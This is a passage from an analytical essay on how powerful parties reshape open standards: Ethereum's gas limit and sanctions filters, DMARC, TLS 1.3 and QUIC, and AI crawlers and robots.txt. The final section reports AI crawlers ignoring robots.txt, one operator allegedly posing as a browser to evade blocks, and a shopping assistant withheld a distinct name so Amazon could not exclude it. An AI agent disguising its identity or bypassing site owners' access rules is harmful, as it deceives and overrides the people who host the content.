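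The bots could provoke a new rule but not choose it, so they fall short of de facto governance power. Their spending also gave them less influence than low-fee payments had in Bitcoin, where miners with empty block space wanted the extra fees and developers followed the miners. On Base, the party that collected the fees also had to keep the network usable, and it cared more about the capacity the bots were using than about the little they paid.

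## Ethereum's gas limit, block builders and rollups

Coinbase can change Base's capacity by itself. On Ethereum's main chain, capacity depends on the gas limit, which is set by validators, who stake ETH for the right to add blocks. Each validator can adjust the limit slightly when it adds a block, but many keep their software's default setting.

### How a proposer moves the limit

The gas limit caps how much computation fits in a block. Every 12 seconds, Ethereum randomly picks a validator to propose the next block, with odds proportional to stake. The proposer may set the limit up to 1/1024 (about 0.1%) above or below the previous block's. If every proposer wanted a limit of 60 million, it could rise from 45 million to that level in 295 blocks, or about an hour.

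Proposers who disagree offset each other's changes to the limit. If a share *p* of the stake wants the higher figure and the rest wants to keep the old one, the limit rises at 2*p* − 1 times its full speed. With 55% in favor, the same increase takes about ten hours, and with 50.1% it takes about three weeks. With less than half in favor, the limit stays near the old figure.

This is close to a formal vote weighted by stake. AI agents that staked their own ETH would vote like any other staker, so their influence here would not be de facto governance power, which by definition needs no vote. A fleet of agents with a tenth of the stake could do little against a united majority, but it would decide the outcome if the rest were evenly split. If the fleet staked through a pool, the pool's operators would usually choose the gas limit setting.

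*EIP-8261* (Busa, 2026) lists what moves the gas limit in practice: validators' own settings, the defaults in their client software, and bids from the outside firms that build most blocks. Several independent teams write Ethereum clients. When one raises its default, every operator who installs the update and keeps the default starts voting for the new limit, perhaps unknowingly.

### From 30 million to 60 million

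In March 2024, the core developer Eric Connor and Mariano Conti, formerly of the lending project MakerDAO, began a campaign called "pump the gas" to raise the gas limit from 30 million to 40 million. According to Unchained, they appealed to individual stakers, staking pools and client teams, and thought the increase might lower fees on the main chain by 15–33%. Validators could have raised the limit within hours, but *Transaction Costs and Speed in the Ethereum Ecosystem* (2026) shows that it stayed at roughly 30 million through January 2025.

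Some campaigners later asked for 60 million. Toni, Marek and colleagues replied in *On Increasing the Block Gas Limit* that this was unsafe. Nodes refuse to pass on blocks larger than 10 MiB, and at 60 million, someone could have filled a block with enough data to exceed that size. The proposer would then have lost its turn despite making a valid block. Toni and colleagues considered limits up to about 40 million workable and suggested starting with 36 million. They wanted to postpone anything higher until after Pectra, a May 2025 upgrade that would shrink the largest possible block by charging more for data-heavy transactions.

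Validators raised the gas limit to 36 million, the developers' figure. In April 2025, *EIP-7935* (Gold, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2025) proposed that every client adopt 60 million as its default. Client teams had found such changes hard to coordinate, so the proposal tied this one to the release of Fusaka, an upgrade that all operators had to install. It did not change the consensus rules. By November 3, the Teku and Erigon clients already came with the new default, according to meeting notes in *All Core Devs* (2025). On November 25, eight days before Fusaka, the limit rose from 45 million to 60 million after more than half of validators had signaled support, according to The Block's *Ethereum raises block gas limit to 60M* (2025).

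It is unclear how many of those validators had chosen the figure and how many had just updated their software. The campaign helped put the subject on the agenda. Toni and colleagues were responding to the campaign, and one participant in the forum discussion of *EIP-8261* said public pressure was instrumental in turning developers' attention back to the main chain. But validators adopted higher limits only after developers endorsed them.

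Crowding is a weaker explanation than campaigners' complaints about high fees in 2024 may suggest. The median block used less than half the limit in every month from January 2024 through March 2026. This doesn't prove that demand was low, because Ethereum's base fee, like Base's, pushes usage back toward a target of half the limit. Fees are a better guide to demand, and by 2026 they were low.

### The 200 million target

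Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, is supposed to make a gas limit of 200 million safe. It gives nodes more time to process each block and lets them see in advance which data the block touches, so they can do more of the work in parallel. It also charges more for adding permanent data. Beiko (2026) reported in *Soldøgn Interop Recap* that about 100 core contributors met in Svalbard in the spring of 2026 and agreed on 200 million as a "floor" for the limit after the upgrade.

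Within days, developers disagreed about the figure. *ACD After Hours* (Kim, 2026) quoted Busa, an Ethereum Foundation engineer, who expected problems above 193 million because a block could then hold more validator deposits than another part of the protocol allowed. Other developers predicted a limit well above 200 million. By August, according to meeting notes in *All Core Devs* (2026), tests supported 200 million and several client teams favored reaching it in steps.

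Current demand would not fill the extra block space. *From 60M to 200M* simulated the first day after the upgrade under twelve combinations of demand and price sensitivity, starting from a base fee at which a plain transfer costs about a third of a cent (at $2,000 per ETH). Reaching the new limit's target of 100 million gas per block would take about 2.5 times the level of demand in a 21-day sample of real transactions. With demand unchanged and users least responsive to price, blocks used 56.5 million gas and the base fee fell almost to zero. The simulation reused existing transactions, so it could not show whether nearly free gas would attract speculative bots, as it did on Base.

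The Defiant noted that the upgrade does not impose a limit of 200 million, because validators still set the limit. Busa's first draft of EIP-8261 would have removed that choice by making a block invalid if its limit differed from a published schedule. One critic accused developers of trying to raise the limit without operators' consent. Others pointed out that a simple majority of validators can start lowering the limit immediately during an attack, whereas changing a scheduled limit would require a new fork and two-thirds of the stake to finalize it.

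A supporter of the draft answered that developers expect operators to follow the community's consensus anyway, as they had during "pump the gas", so the vote was a slow way to reach the same result. The supporter also thought it dangerous to let anyone with 50.1% of the stake push the limit to any level. Another participant said that miners and stakers had always followed developers' advice on safe limits, but still wanted to keep the vote as protection against capture. This participant also complained that clients had been shipping new defaults before stakers chose them.

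In the final version, Busa rewrote the proposal as an optional schedule of default gas limits. Validators may still vote for any limit, and a client should only warn them if theirs is above the scheduled one. But the change makes the default more powerful, because every validator without its own setting would switch at the same moment if its client uses the schedule.

Glamsterdam reached the Sepolia test network on October 6, 2026. Developers then postponed its next trial, on the Hoodi test network, because a security firm had found existing projects that relied on the old gas prices and would become vulnerable under the new ones. In an early December update, the Ethereum Foundation (2026) scheduled the trial for December 15, seven weeks later than planned, with a gas limit of 200 million and no changes to the upgrade. The upgrade will reach the main chain only after this trial.

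### Block builders and the sanctions filter

Most validators also let specialized builders choose the contents of their blocks. Traders send these builders profitable combinations of transactions, and the builders assemble whole blocks and bid to have them used. A relay, which builders and validators both trust, checks each block and forwards the bid. The validator's MEV-Boost software accepts the highest bid, and the validator signs the block before seeing its contents. The relay then releases them.

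Validators earn more this way with very little effort. *SoK* (2026), a survey of trading profits on blockchains, reports that over 85% of blocks came through this system within two months of the Merge, Ethereum's September 2022 switch from mining to staking. Another survey, *SoK* (2025), reports that more than 90% of validators use MEV-Boost regularly. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (2026) found that three builders controlled about 90% of block production between October 2024 and August 2025.

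In August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where coins came from. Some relays, including one run by Flashbots, stopped accepting blocks with transactions involving sanctioned addresses. Ethereum's rules did not change, but the share of blocks passing through these relays reached 80% in November 2022, according to The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* (2023).

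This kind of filter delays a transaction without excluding it. If a share *f* of blocks is filtered, a listed transaction that pays an adequate fee waits an average of 1/(1 − *f*) blocks. At 80%, that is five blocks, or one minute instead of 12 seconds, and fewer than 1 in 250 such transactions would wait more than five minutes. Blockworks' *Is Ethereum Censorship a Concern Post-Merge?* reported Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's view that a brief delay was not a practical problem. The filter would have been far more serious if a majority of the stake had also refused to build on blocks that contained listed transactions, which would have worked like a new consensus rule.

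The filters also missed some transactions involving sanctioned addresses. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that every relay, including those that promised to comply with sanctions, had let some through. For instance, OFAC added new addresses on November 8, 2022, but Flashbots did not update its relay's list until November 10.

Tornado Cash's users suffered much more than a short delay. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) describes wallets that disabled access to the service and companies that refused to forward its transactions. As people stopped using the service, the remaining users had a smaller crowd to hide in, which gave others less reason to join. These changes happened at around the same time, so nobody can say how much of the decline in use the relays caused.

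By May 2023 the share of blocks from filtering relays had fallen to 27%, and over 60% of validators were using relays that did not filter. A validator can add such a relay to its list at no cost and may receive better bids. On one day in August 2026, MEV Watch, a site that tracks relays' policies, counted 4,389 blocks delivered by Ultra Sound, which does not filter. Ethereum produces at most 7,200 blocks a day, so at most 39% came only through filtering relays. The share of filtered blocks could be higher, because builders may filter on their own and MEV Watch classifies relays without inspecting blocks.

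Validators enforced sanctions without intending to, because they wanted the best price for their blocks and the few relays that could offer it were exposed to legal pressure. A fleet of AI agents with many profitable transactions could influence the same market by sending them all to one builder. That builder could then outbid its rivals more often, and its policy on which transactions to exclude would apply to more blocks, even if the agents had never considered that policy.

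Glamsterdam moves the auction into Ethereum's own rules, a design known as enshrined proposer-builder separation (ePBS), so validators will no longer have to trust a relay to deliver a block or the payment for it. Builders can still leave transactions out, which developers plan to address in a later upgrade, Hegotá, with a mechanism called FOCIL. A group of validators would list pending transactions, and other validators would vote against a block that left out listed transactions it had room for. Early prototypes were working by May 2026, according to Beiko.

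### Rollups and the price of data

Rollups such as Base are among Ethereum's heaviest users. Until March 2024, they recorded their data in ordinary transactions and competed with everyone else for gas. The EIP-4844 upgrade then introduced blobs, 128-kilobyte packets of data that nodes delete after about 18 days. Blobs have their own capacity and their own fee, so a rush of trading on the main chain doesn't necessarily raise the price of rollup data. Unchained reported that some rollups' fees fell by 99% almost immediately.

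Developers probably would not have created blobs without rollups' demand for data space, but rollups could not get blobs by paying more for existing space. A new type of data on Ethereum required a hard fork, which developers had to design and schedule. In Bitcoin, by contrast, people offering low fees needed only a few miners and nodes to ignore a default setting.

Validators do not vote on the number of blobs either. One participant in the *EIP-8261* discussion explained that the early numbers were too small for safe voting. The gas limit moves in steps of 0.1%, but the first blob target was three per block, so adding one blob would have raised it by a third. A few staking pools could suddenly have put the chain at risk.

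Developers doubled the blob target to six in Pectra. Fusaka then let validators check samples of the blob data instead of downloading all of it, which raised the theoretical capacity eightfold, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Priorities Update for 2026* (2026). Two smaller forks then changed only the number of blobs. The Ethereum Foundation told node operators in *checkpoint 7* (2025) that the Fusaka software already contained the settings for both, so installing one update committed them to three forks.

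Rollups were not filling the blob space they already had. In the 2026 discussion, a defender of the developers' choices put average use at three to four blobs per block, below even the target that applied before Fusaka. The increases in blob capacity therefore look more like preparation for future customers than a response to a shortage, although averages can hide busy periods. Unused space had let the blob fee fall almost to nothing at times, so Fusaka introduced a minimum tied to the price of ordinary gas, which raised what rollups pay in quiet periods.

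The timing suggests that demand gave developers a reason to expand capacity, but that they decided how much and when in open meetings and mailing threads. Fees were high in 2024, but the gas limit did not rise for ten months, and later increases in both gas and blobs went ahead without a clear shortage. Rollups also have engineers who can argue their case in person. At the August 2026 meeting, participants warned that a proposed new account type could cause trouble for rollups, and the developers set up a separate call to address the objection. Agents that only bought blobs would add to measured demand, but somebody would still have to represent their interests in these discussions.

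## Email, TLS and transport standards set by large operators

Most internet protocols don't require everyone to switch together, unlike Ethereum, where rollups got cheaper data space only after a hard fork. Two computers can use any version that both support, so a company with a popular browser or mail service can introduce a change by itself and leave the IETF to standardize it later.

### Yahoo's reject policy

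Anyone can put a false sender address on an email. Two older systems, SPF and DKIM, let receiving servers check part of the message. SPF lets the owner of a domain such as yahoo.com list the servers that may send its mail, but the check covers only the return address for bounces, which readers rarely see. With DKIM, the sending server signs the message, and the signature fails if someone later alters the signed parts.

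DMARC ties these checks to the domain in the From line. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a matching domain. The From domain's owner publishes a preference for handling messages that fail: "none", "quarantine" (treat as suspicious) or "reject".

Messages sent through mailing lists tend to fail both checks. When a Yahoo user posts to a list, the list's server resends the message with its own return address, so SPF passes only for the list's domain. If the server also adds a footer or a subject tag, it breaks Yahoo's signature. The message then fails DMARC even though the Yahoo user wrote it.

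This caused little trouble while strict policies mostly covered automated mail such as bank notices. Over a weekend in early April 2014, Yahoo set its policy to "reject" for yahoo.com, the domain of its ordinary users. Virus Bulletin's *Yahoo's DMARC policy wreaks havoc among mailing lists* (2014) reports that Yahoo apparently wanted to stop phishing messages that forged its addresses. *DMARC from the perspective of the listadmin* (2014), written by the operator of several small community lists, reports that about a third of the addresses on almost every list began bouncing mail from Yahoo users. The damage would have been much worse if Gmail had already been following Yahoo's policy.

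Some of the people affected had no connection with Yahoo. List software usually removes an address after repeated bounces because the mailbox appears to be dead. Subscribers whose mail provider enforced Yahoo's policy could therefore lose their subscriptions when other people posted from Yahoo accounts.

In *Yahoo Addresses a Security Problem by Breaking Every Mailing List*, Levine (2014) suggested some stopgaps for list operators: bar Yahoo users from posting, tell them to open an account elsewhere, or modify the list software to replace Yahoo addresses with something like "Address redacted". Replacing the address became the usual solution. A post from bob@example.com may now arrive from the list's own address or from a long substitute address that contains Bob's, which makes it harder to see who wrote the message or to reply privately.

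Yahoo did all this before DMARC had a finished specification. A group of companies had developed DMARC outside the IETF, and the first version entered the IETF's document series only in 2015, as an informational document, according to EmailKarma's *Preparing Your DMARC Records for DMARCbis*. Yahoo's policy was a request, and it broke the lists only because other mail providers had already installed software that honored such requests.

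### Twelve years of repairs

In 2016 the IETF cataloged the damage to forwarded mail in RFC 7960. In 2019 it published an experimental remedy, the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC). Each forwarder that uses ARC records the results of its checks when a message arrives, then signs that record. The final receiver can see that the message passed before the list altered it, but has to decide whether to trust the list's operator, who could have invented the results.

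No such remedy is widely used, according to the current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026). *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) proposed ending the ARC experiment and applying its lessons to DKIM2, a planned successor to DKIM. On the working group's mailing list, Seth (2026) disagreed, reporting evidence of strong adoption and arguing that ARC should keep its status until a replacement exists. As of November 2026, ARC was still experimental and the group's chair had proposed waiting for DKIM2, according to *ARC is being retired* (2026), an article by the email security vendor Suped.

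DMARC joined the IETF's Standards Track on May 20, 2026, as *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports. Its drafters had argued over how firmly to discourage general-purpose mail domains from publishing a reject policy, as Yahoo had done. In *DMARCbis WGLC Significant(ish) Issue* (2024), the editor Todd Herr noted that one passage of the draft said these domains "must not" publish such a policy while another said "should not". Herr's message reached the group from a substitute address at dmarc.ietf.org, so the list revising DMARC was also using the workaround.

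The final text uses "should not" for domains whose users might post to lists, and the stronger "must not" for receivers that would reject a message because of the sender's policy alone. Herr and Levine concede that few receivers make allowances for lists and that "it is unlikely that any advice in this document will change that". They say list operators now accept rewritten addresses as "a fact of life". After twelve years, the IETF had written a rule against rejecting mail on policy alone, but did not expect large operators to follow it.

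Google and Yahoo have made DMARC close to compulsory for businesses. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts to use SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC policy (which may be "none") and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Yahoo introduced similar rules for bulk senders at the same time. Because Gmail controls what reaches its users' inboxes, a company must comply or risk losing those readers.

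Sending more mail gives a sender no leverage over these standards, since crossing 5,000 messages a day only brings more obligations. AI agents that sent bulk mail would have about as much influence as a newsletter company. Their influence would be more like Gmail's if they decided which messages millions of people saw.

### TLS 1.3 and the equipment that blocked it

TLS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. The browser first lists the versions and features it supports, and the server picks from the list. Firewalls, proxies and other middleboxes between them often inspect this exchange. *Can I haz TLS 1.3 ?* (Böck, 2017) quotes a message explaining that some middleboxes "fail closed", meaning that they block a connection they don't understand.

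Browser makers had faced a similar problem with TLS 1.2, when some servers rejected connections from browsers that offered it. According to Cloudflare's *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, most browsers responded by retrying with older versions. This kept websites working but let an attacker force a weaker version by disrupting the first attempt. The designers of TLS 1.3 avoided these rejections by having the browser put "TLS 1.2" in the old version field and list TLS 1.3 in an extension that older servers ignore.

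Middleboxes still failed when a server accepted the new version. Developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, reported that connection failures rose from 1.7% to 7.7% in an early test, and they abandoned that rollout. *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues* (Rescorla, 2017), by the editor of the TLS 1.3 specification, compared several companies' results. The added failures were minimal at Facebook, about 1.5 percentage points in Firefox and about 3.4 in Chrome, but the companies had used different methods and tested different populations.

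The working group could either let browsers fall back to TLS 1.2 again or make TLS 1.3 look more like TLS 1.2. Chrome's developers found that the second option worked. In the standard's "compatibility mode", the browser sends a session ID that it doesn't need, and both sides send a dummy message left over from TLS 1.2. This makes the new connection look to a middlebox like a resumed TLS 1.2 session.

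| Test, 2017 | Failures with TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 undisguised | TLS 1.3 disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome beta, early test | 1.7% | 7.7% | not tested |
| Chrome 63 beta | 1.4% | not reported | 1.2% |
| Firefox beta, connecting to Gmail | 1.58% | 2.91% | 1.63% |
| Firefox Nightly, connecting to Facebook | 4.85% | 5.02% | 4.81% |

The Firefox test against Gmail is the most informative because every browser tried every version. *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment* (Rescorla, 2017) reports that 160,809 browsers each requested a small file five times per version, and a version counted as failed only if all five attempts failed. Undisguised TLS 1.3 raised the failure rate by 1.33 percentage points, or about one browser in 75, and the disguise removed nearly all of that increase. (One count in the post seems to be a copying error, but correcting it would raise the 2.91% only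 to 2.95%.) *More compatibility measurement results* (Rescorla, 2017) reports the Facebook test, which used a later draft and a smaller sample and found no statistically significant differences.

The equipment makers had not tried to influence TLS 1.3. According to Chromium's developers, the equipment had never implemented TLS 1.2 correctly, but nobody noticed until a new version arrived. The faults still worked as a veto because people blame the browser when websites stop opening after an update, so Chrome and Firefox would have lost users because of other companies' firewalls.

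In December 2017, *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome* (Benjamin, 2017) named some of the products. Some Canon printers contained a library that used the number 40 for an obscure extension. TLS 1.3 drafts had given the same number to an essential extension, which received a new number in the January 2018 draft. Some Cisco firewalls passed on parts of the browser's message that they did not understand. Chromium later listed the updates that Cisco and Palo Alto Networks products needed, and Chrome temporarily omitted a protection against forced downgrades on connections that such products might be intercepting.

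The veto was narrow. Rescorla called the changes "a bit annoying but basically superficial", and none of them weakened the cryptography. But the changes have lasted, and the IETF kept compatibility mode in its July 2026 edition of TLS 1.3 even though that edition makes the TLS 1.2 specification obsolete, according to the RFC Editor's *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026).

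Browser developers now try to expose such faults before they spread. Benjamin (2020), in *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility*, reserved groups of meaningless values for browsers to include at random among the features they offer. Correct servers ignore these values, but faulty ones fail immediately, while their makers can still fix them easily. Benjamin writes that without this practice, developers may find years later that an extension point in the protocol has "rusted shut".

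GREASE would not have caught most of the 2017 failures, though. A server must never select one of GREASE's meaningless values, so the values don't reveal how a middlebox behaves after a server accepts something new. GREASE also works best when a popular browser sends the values, because a manufacturer will quickly hear about a product that blocks Chrome.

### SPDY and QUIC

Google makes Chrome and runs Search and YouTube, so it can change both ends of a very large number of connections. In 2009 it announced SPDY, a protocol to replace the way browsers requested pages. SPDY could mix many responses together on one connection, where the existing version of HTTP normally delivered them one at a time. Chrome used SPDY with servers that supported it and ordinary HTTP with the rest, so Google could experiment without breaking connections to other servers.

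Firefox and Twitter had adopted SPDY by 2012, when the IETF's working group chose it as the starting point for HTTP/2 over rival proposals, including one from Microsoft. The group then replaced SPDY's header compression because researchers had shown that attackers could use it to recover secrets. HTTP/2 became a standard in 2015, and Google removed SPDY from Chrome the following year.

QUIC replaced more of the system, including TCP, which most web traffic used. TCP delivers data strictly in order, so one lost packet holds up everything behind it. QUIC sends data in separate streams, and a packet lost from one need not delay the others. It runs over UDP, a minimal protocol that most network equipment already forwards. It also opens the connection and sets up encryption in the same steps, which makes setup faster.

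Google began testing QUIC on its own traffic in 2013. By 2017 its engineers reported that QUIC carried over 30% of the traffic leaving Google and had cut the delay for search results by 8% on desktop computers and 3.6% on phones. YouTube videos also paused less often to load. Few outsiders could have run such a test or checked its results. An earlier IETF protocol, SCTP, had offered separate streams since 2000 but never carried much web traffic, partly because much equipment did not support it.

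The IETF formed a QUIC working group in 2016 and published the standard in 2021. It kept Google's basic design but changed so much that the two versions could not communicate.

| Feature | Google's QUIC | IETF QUIC |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up encryption | Google's own method | TLS 1.3 |
| Intended use | Mainly web traffic | Any application, with a separate standard, HTTP/3, for the web |
| Header compression | Same method as HTTP/2 | A new method that copes with data arriving out of order |
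| Packet numbers | Visible to the network | Encrypted |
| Connection identifiers | One of fixed length | Several of varying length, which makes it harder to track a device between networks |

Google's early deployment of QUIC settled what the IETF would work on and much of the design, but other participants changed important details, and Google had to move Chrome and its servers to the IETF's version. Google had reason to accept this because it wanted other companies' browsers and servers to use QUIC.

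Middleboxes were part of the reason for hiding packet numbers. When Google changed a single bit in QUIC's visible header in 2016, one brand of firewall began dropping packets because its makers had relied on the old value. APNIC's *TCP path brokenness and transport layer evolution* (2020) reported that middleboxes disrupted traffic on 5.6% of network paths, and predicted that encryption like QUIC's would solve much of this problem. *Prohibit TLS 1.3 middlebox compatibility mode* (martinthomson, 2020) proposed banning the TLS 1.3 disguise from QUIC, where it serves no purpose, and the final standard includes the ban.

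Network operators objected that they would no longer be able to measure delays. The working group gave them one visible bit that changes about once per round trip, and either end of the connection can leave it switched off. Operators can still block QUIC, but browsers then fall back to TCP and the page still loads. Google loses some speed when QUIC is blocked, whereas a TLS 1.3 failure could prevent the page from opening.

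### The banks' request

In older versions of TLS, a browser could choose a secret and encrypt it with the server's long-term RSA key. Anyone who held the matching private key could later decrypt a recording of the connection. Many companies gave that key to monitoring equipment, which read copies of their traffic without interrupting it. TLS 1.3 uses temporary keys that both sides discard, so stealing the server's long-term key does not expose old traffic, a property called forward secrecy. According to Rapid7 (2016), a security company, the TLS working group had removed the RSA method from its draft in mid-2014.

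In September 2016, Andrew Kennedy wrote to the TLS working group on behalf of BITS, which represented about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies. He said that almost all of these companies used passive decryption to detect fraud and intrusions, trace faults and supervise employees whose communications they had to keep by law. He argued that software on every device would be harder to manage, and that an employee under supervision might disable it. He also said that intercepting proxies would add delay and that exporting each connection's temporary key would not scale on busy servers. BITS asked the group to delay its final review until the standard included a workable solution.

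Kenny (2016) replied "no", saying that the group was trying to build a more secure internet and had dropped RSA key exchange about a dozen drafts earlier. BITS answered that it was not simply asking for RSA's return. In *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3*, Rescorla, writing as Ekr (2016), invited Kennedy to describe the companies' needs without assuming a particular method. The group did not restore the old key exchange.

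The lateness of Kennedy's request can't fully explain why the group refused it, because the group changed TLS 1.3 to suit faulty middleboxes more than a year later. Those changes had almost no effect on security, while the banks wanted a way around one of the new version's main protections. A poorer or less organized group than the banks would probably have received the same answer.

The banks also had little leverage. If the group ignored middleboxes, websites would stop opening for ordinary people, whereas ignoring the banks would hurt the banks' own monitoring. The banks could delay even that by keeping TLS 1.2 inside their networks, and most customers would never notice if the banks' websites stayed on it too. Kennedy acknowledged that browser makers might eventually force the companies to upgrade by dropping TLS 1.2, so the banks were the more dependent side.

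Supporters of passive decryption kept proposing ways to allow it. In July 2017 the cryptographer Matthew Green and four co-authors proposed that servers in data centers reuse one key that monitoring equipment could also hold. By December, a participant in the discussion *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome* was calling it a "bad-idea" draft that the group knew was dead. Another proposal, which would have required the browser's consent, failed to win adoption in March 2018.

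Supporters then turned to ETSI, a European standards body, which published a version called Enterprise TLS later that year. ETSI changed the name after the IETF objected. Ordinary browsers can connect to servers that use it, because a server can reuse a key without any change to the browser. Companies got a published method for monitoring their own servers without changing the standard everyone else used.

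### What separated the outcomes

| Episode | What the party controlled | Who suffered if others did not adapt | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, 2014 | Mail policy for its users' addresses | List operators and subscribers, including Yahoo's own users | Losing Yahoo users from the list |
| Bulk-sender rules, 2024 | Access to inboxes | Senders | Losing readers at Gmail or Yahoo |
| Middleboxes, 2017 | A point on the path between browser and server | Browser users and makers | Failed connections |
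| SPDY and QUIC | A browser and large websites | Almost nobody, because ordinary HTTP still worked | Slower pages |
| Banks, 2016–2018 | Their own servers and networks | The banks | Almost nothing |

Google and Yahoo could act without permission because they controlled endpoints. The banks also controlled endpoints and could change their own servers, but their refusal to upgrade would not have disrupted anyone else's connection. Middleboxes were not endpoints, but they could break connections between people who had never heard of the companies that made them. To change a common standard against others' wishes, a party needed to make failure harmful to someone else who could not easily avoid it.

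A website could ignore QUIC and still serve every Chrome user, so Google had to show that QUIC was faster and accept other people's changes to it. Yahoo did not have to persuade mailing list operators, because every list with Yahoo members had to respond. Both companies got much of what they wanted, but only the IETF's version of QUIC came out of a real negotiation with the people who would use it.

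An agent fleet that browses through someone else's software would control neither endpoint, and the company that makes the software would hold much of the fleet's influence. The fleet could still obstruct a new standard by accident. If millions of agents shared a client that failed on unfamiliar features, and websites depended on their purchases, developers might work around the fault as they did with firewalls. Websites that did not need the agents could block them, although robots.txt, the file that lists pages crawlers should avoid, is only a request.

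## AI crawlers and the robots.txt convention

Crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, can ignore robots.txt, but for decades most of the large ones obeyed it. AI companies' crawlers have badly strained that convention, so AI traffic is already putting pressure on an open standard.

### The bargain with search engines

In 1994 crawlers were overwhelming the site of a webmaster named Martijn Koster, who proposed a file listing the pages they should not visit. *The Case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, a paper for an IETF workshop, recounts that search engines adopted the file and kept it as an informal standard for more than 20 years. The IETF published the standard as RFC 9309 in 2022.

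A robots.txt file contains groups of rules, each of which names one crawler, or all of them, and lists the paths it may or may not fetch. A site can disallow GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and still allow OAI-SearchBot, which serves ChatGPT's search feature. The IETF's *Robots Exclusion Protocol* says that crawlers "are requested to honor" these rules and that the rules are "not a form of access authorization". Operators choose the names their crawlers announce and whether to comply.

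Search engines had good reason to comply with robots.txt, because sites might block an engine that ignored it. Sites also had reason to let search engines in, since a site that barred an engine would disappear from its results.

A chatbot can answer a question from a page without sending anyone to it, so sites get much less in return for being crawled. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, compares the pages a company's crawlers request with the visits its services refer. In July 2025 it counted about 5 pages per visit for Google, 1,100 for OpenAI and 38,000 for Anthropic. The AI companies' figures are probably too high, because visits from mobile apps often carry no record of where they came from. Cloudflare also sells tools for blocking crawlers, so it has an interest in high figures. Even if Anthropic's figure is ten times too high, the true one is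 about 3,800 pages per visit.

### Heavier traffic, weaker compliance

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that its bandwidth use for images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic, so a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely as a reader's to be an expensive one. Readers tend to want the same popular pages, which Wikimedia copies to data centers near them. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which have to come from a main data center at greater expense.

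TollBit, a company that charges bots for access to publishers' sites, counted one AI bot visit for every 200 human visits in early 2025 and one for every 31 by the end of the year. In mid-2025, Cloudflare attributed nearly 80% of AI crawling to training. Fetching pages for individual users was a small category, but Cloudflare reported that it grew more than 15-fold during 2025.

AI crawlers' compliance with robots.txt fell as their traffic grew. TollBit reported that the share of AI bots' requests going to pages disallowed by robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to about 13% by the second quarter of 2025. TollBit profits from alarm about this, but a Duke University team with no commercial stake also found weak compliance in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025). The team varied the robots.txt files on its institution's websites and observed 130 self-declared bots for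 40 days. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. One university's websites are a narrow sample. Such studies also have trouble identifying crawlers that pose as ordinary browsers, so they probably understate noncompliance.

Site owners began to rely more on robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit of web sources used to train AI, found that within a year robots.txt rules fully restricted over 28% of the most actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used training dataset.

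### Agents that fetch a page for someone

A training crawler gathers pages in bulk for future models, while an agent may fetch a page because a user has just asked about it. OpenAI makes these user-initiated requests under the name ChatGPT-User, and since December 2025 it has told site owners that robots.txt may not apply to them because a user initiates them. Google and Perplexity take a similar position on their own user-triggered fetchers, while Anthropic lets sites exclude its equivalent, Claude-User, through robots.txt. Modern Retail (2025) reported in November that Amazon had added ChatGPT-User to the names it disallows in robots.txt, alongside GPTBot, although on OpenAI's interpretation that entry may have no effect.

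The companies argue that a person with a browser never consults robots.txt, and that an agent is just another way for the same person to read the same page. RFC 9309 gives them some support, since its example of a crawler is a search engine that follows links from page to page. But it defines crawlers broadly, as "automated clients", which could include an agent.

The comparison with a browser is convincing when an agent fetches one page, but less so when one question sets off dozens of fetches. The site still pays to serve those pages, and nobody sees its advertisements. The distinction between users' requests and crawling also depends on operators labeling their own traffic honestly. In August 2025 Cloudflare set up new websites whose robots.txt barred all bots, asked Perplexity's search service about them, and got detailed answers. It accused Perplexity of identifying itself as a browser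 when sites blocked its declared crawler. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken users' requests for crawling and had attributed another company's traffic to it. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disputed traffic, in effect deciding what robots.txt means for its own customers.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products would not be authorized in the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to have the assistant announce a name that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Without a distinct name, Amazon could not single out the assistant in a robots.txt rule.

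In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written for Amazon, Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of intruding covertly. Amazon sued Perplexity days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district judge barred Perplexity's shopping assistant from Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused that order about a week later (*Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). It threw the order out on August 4.

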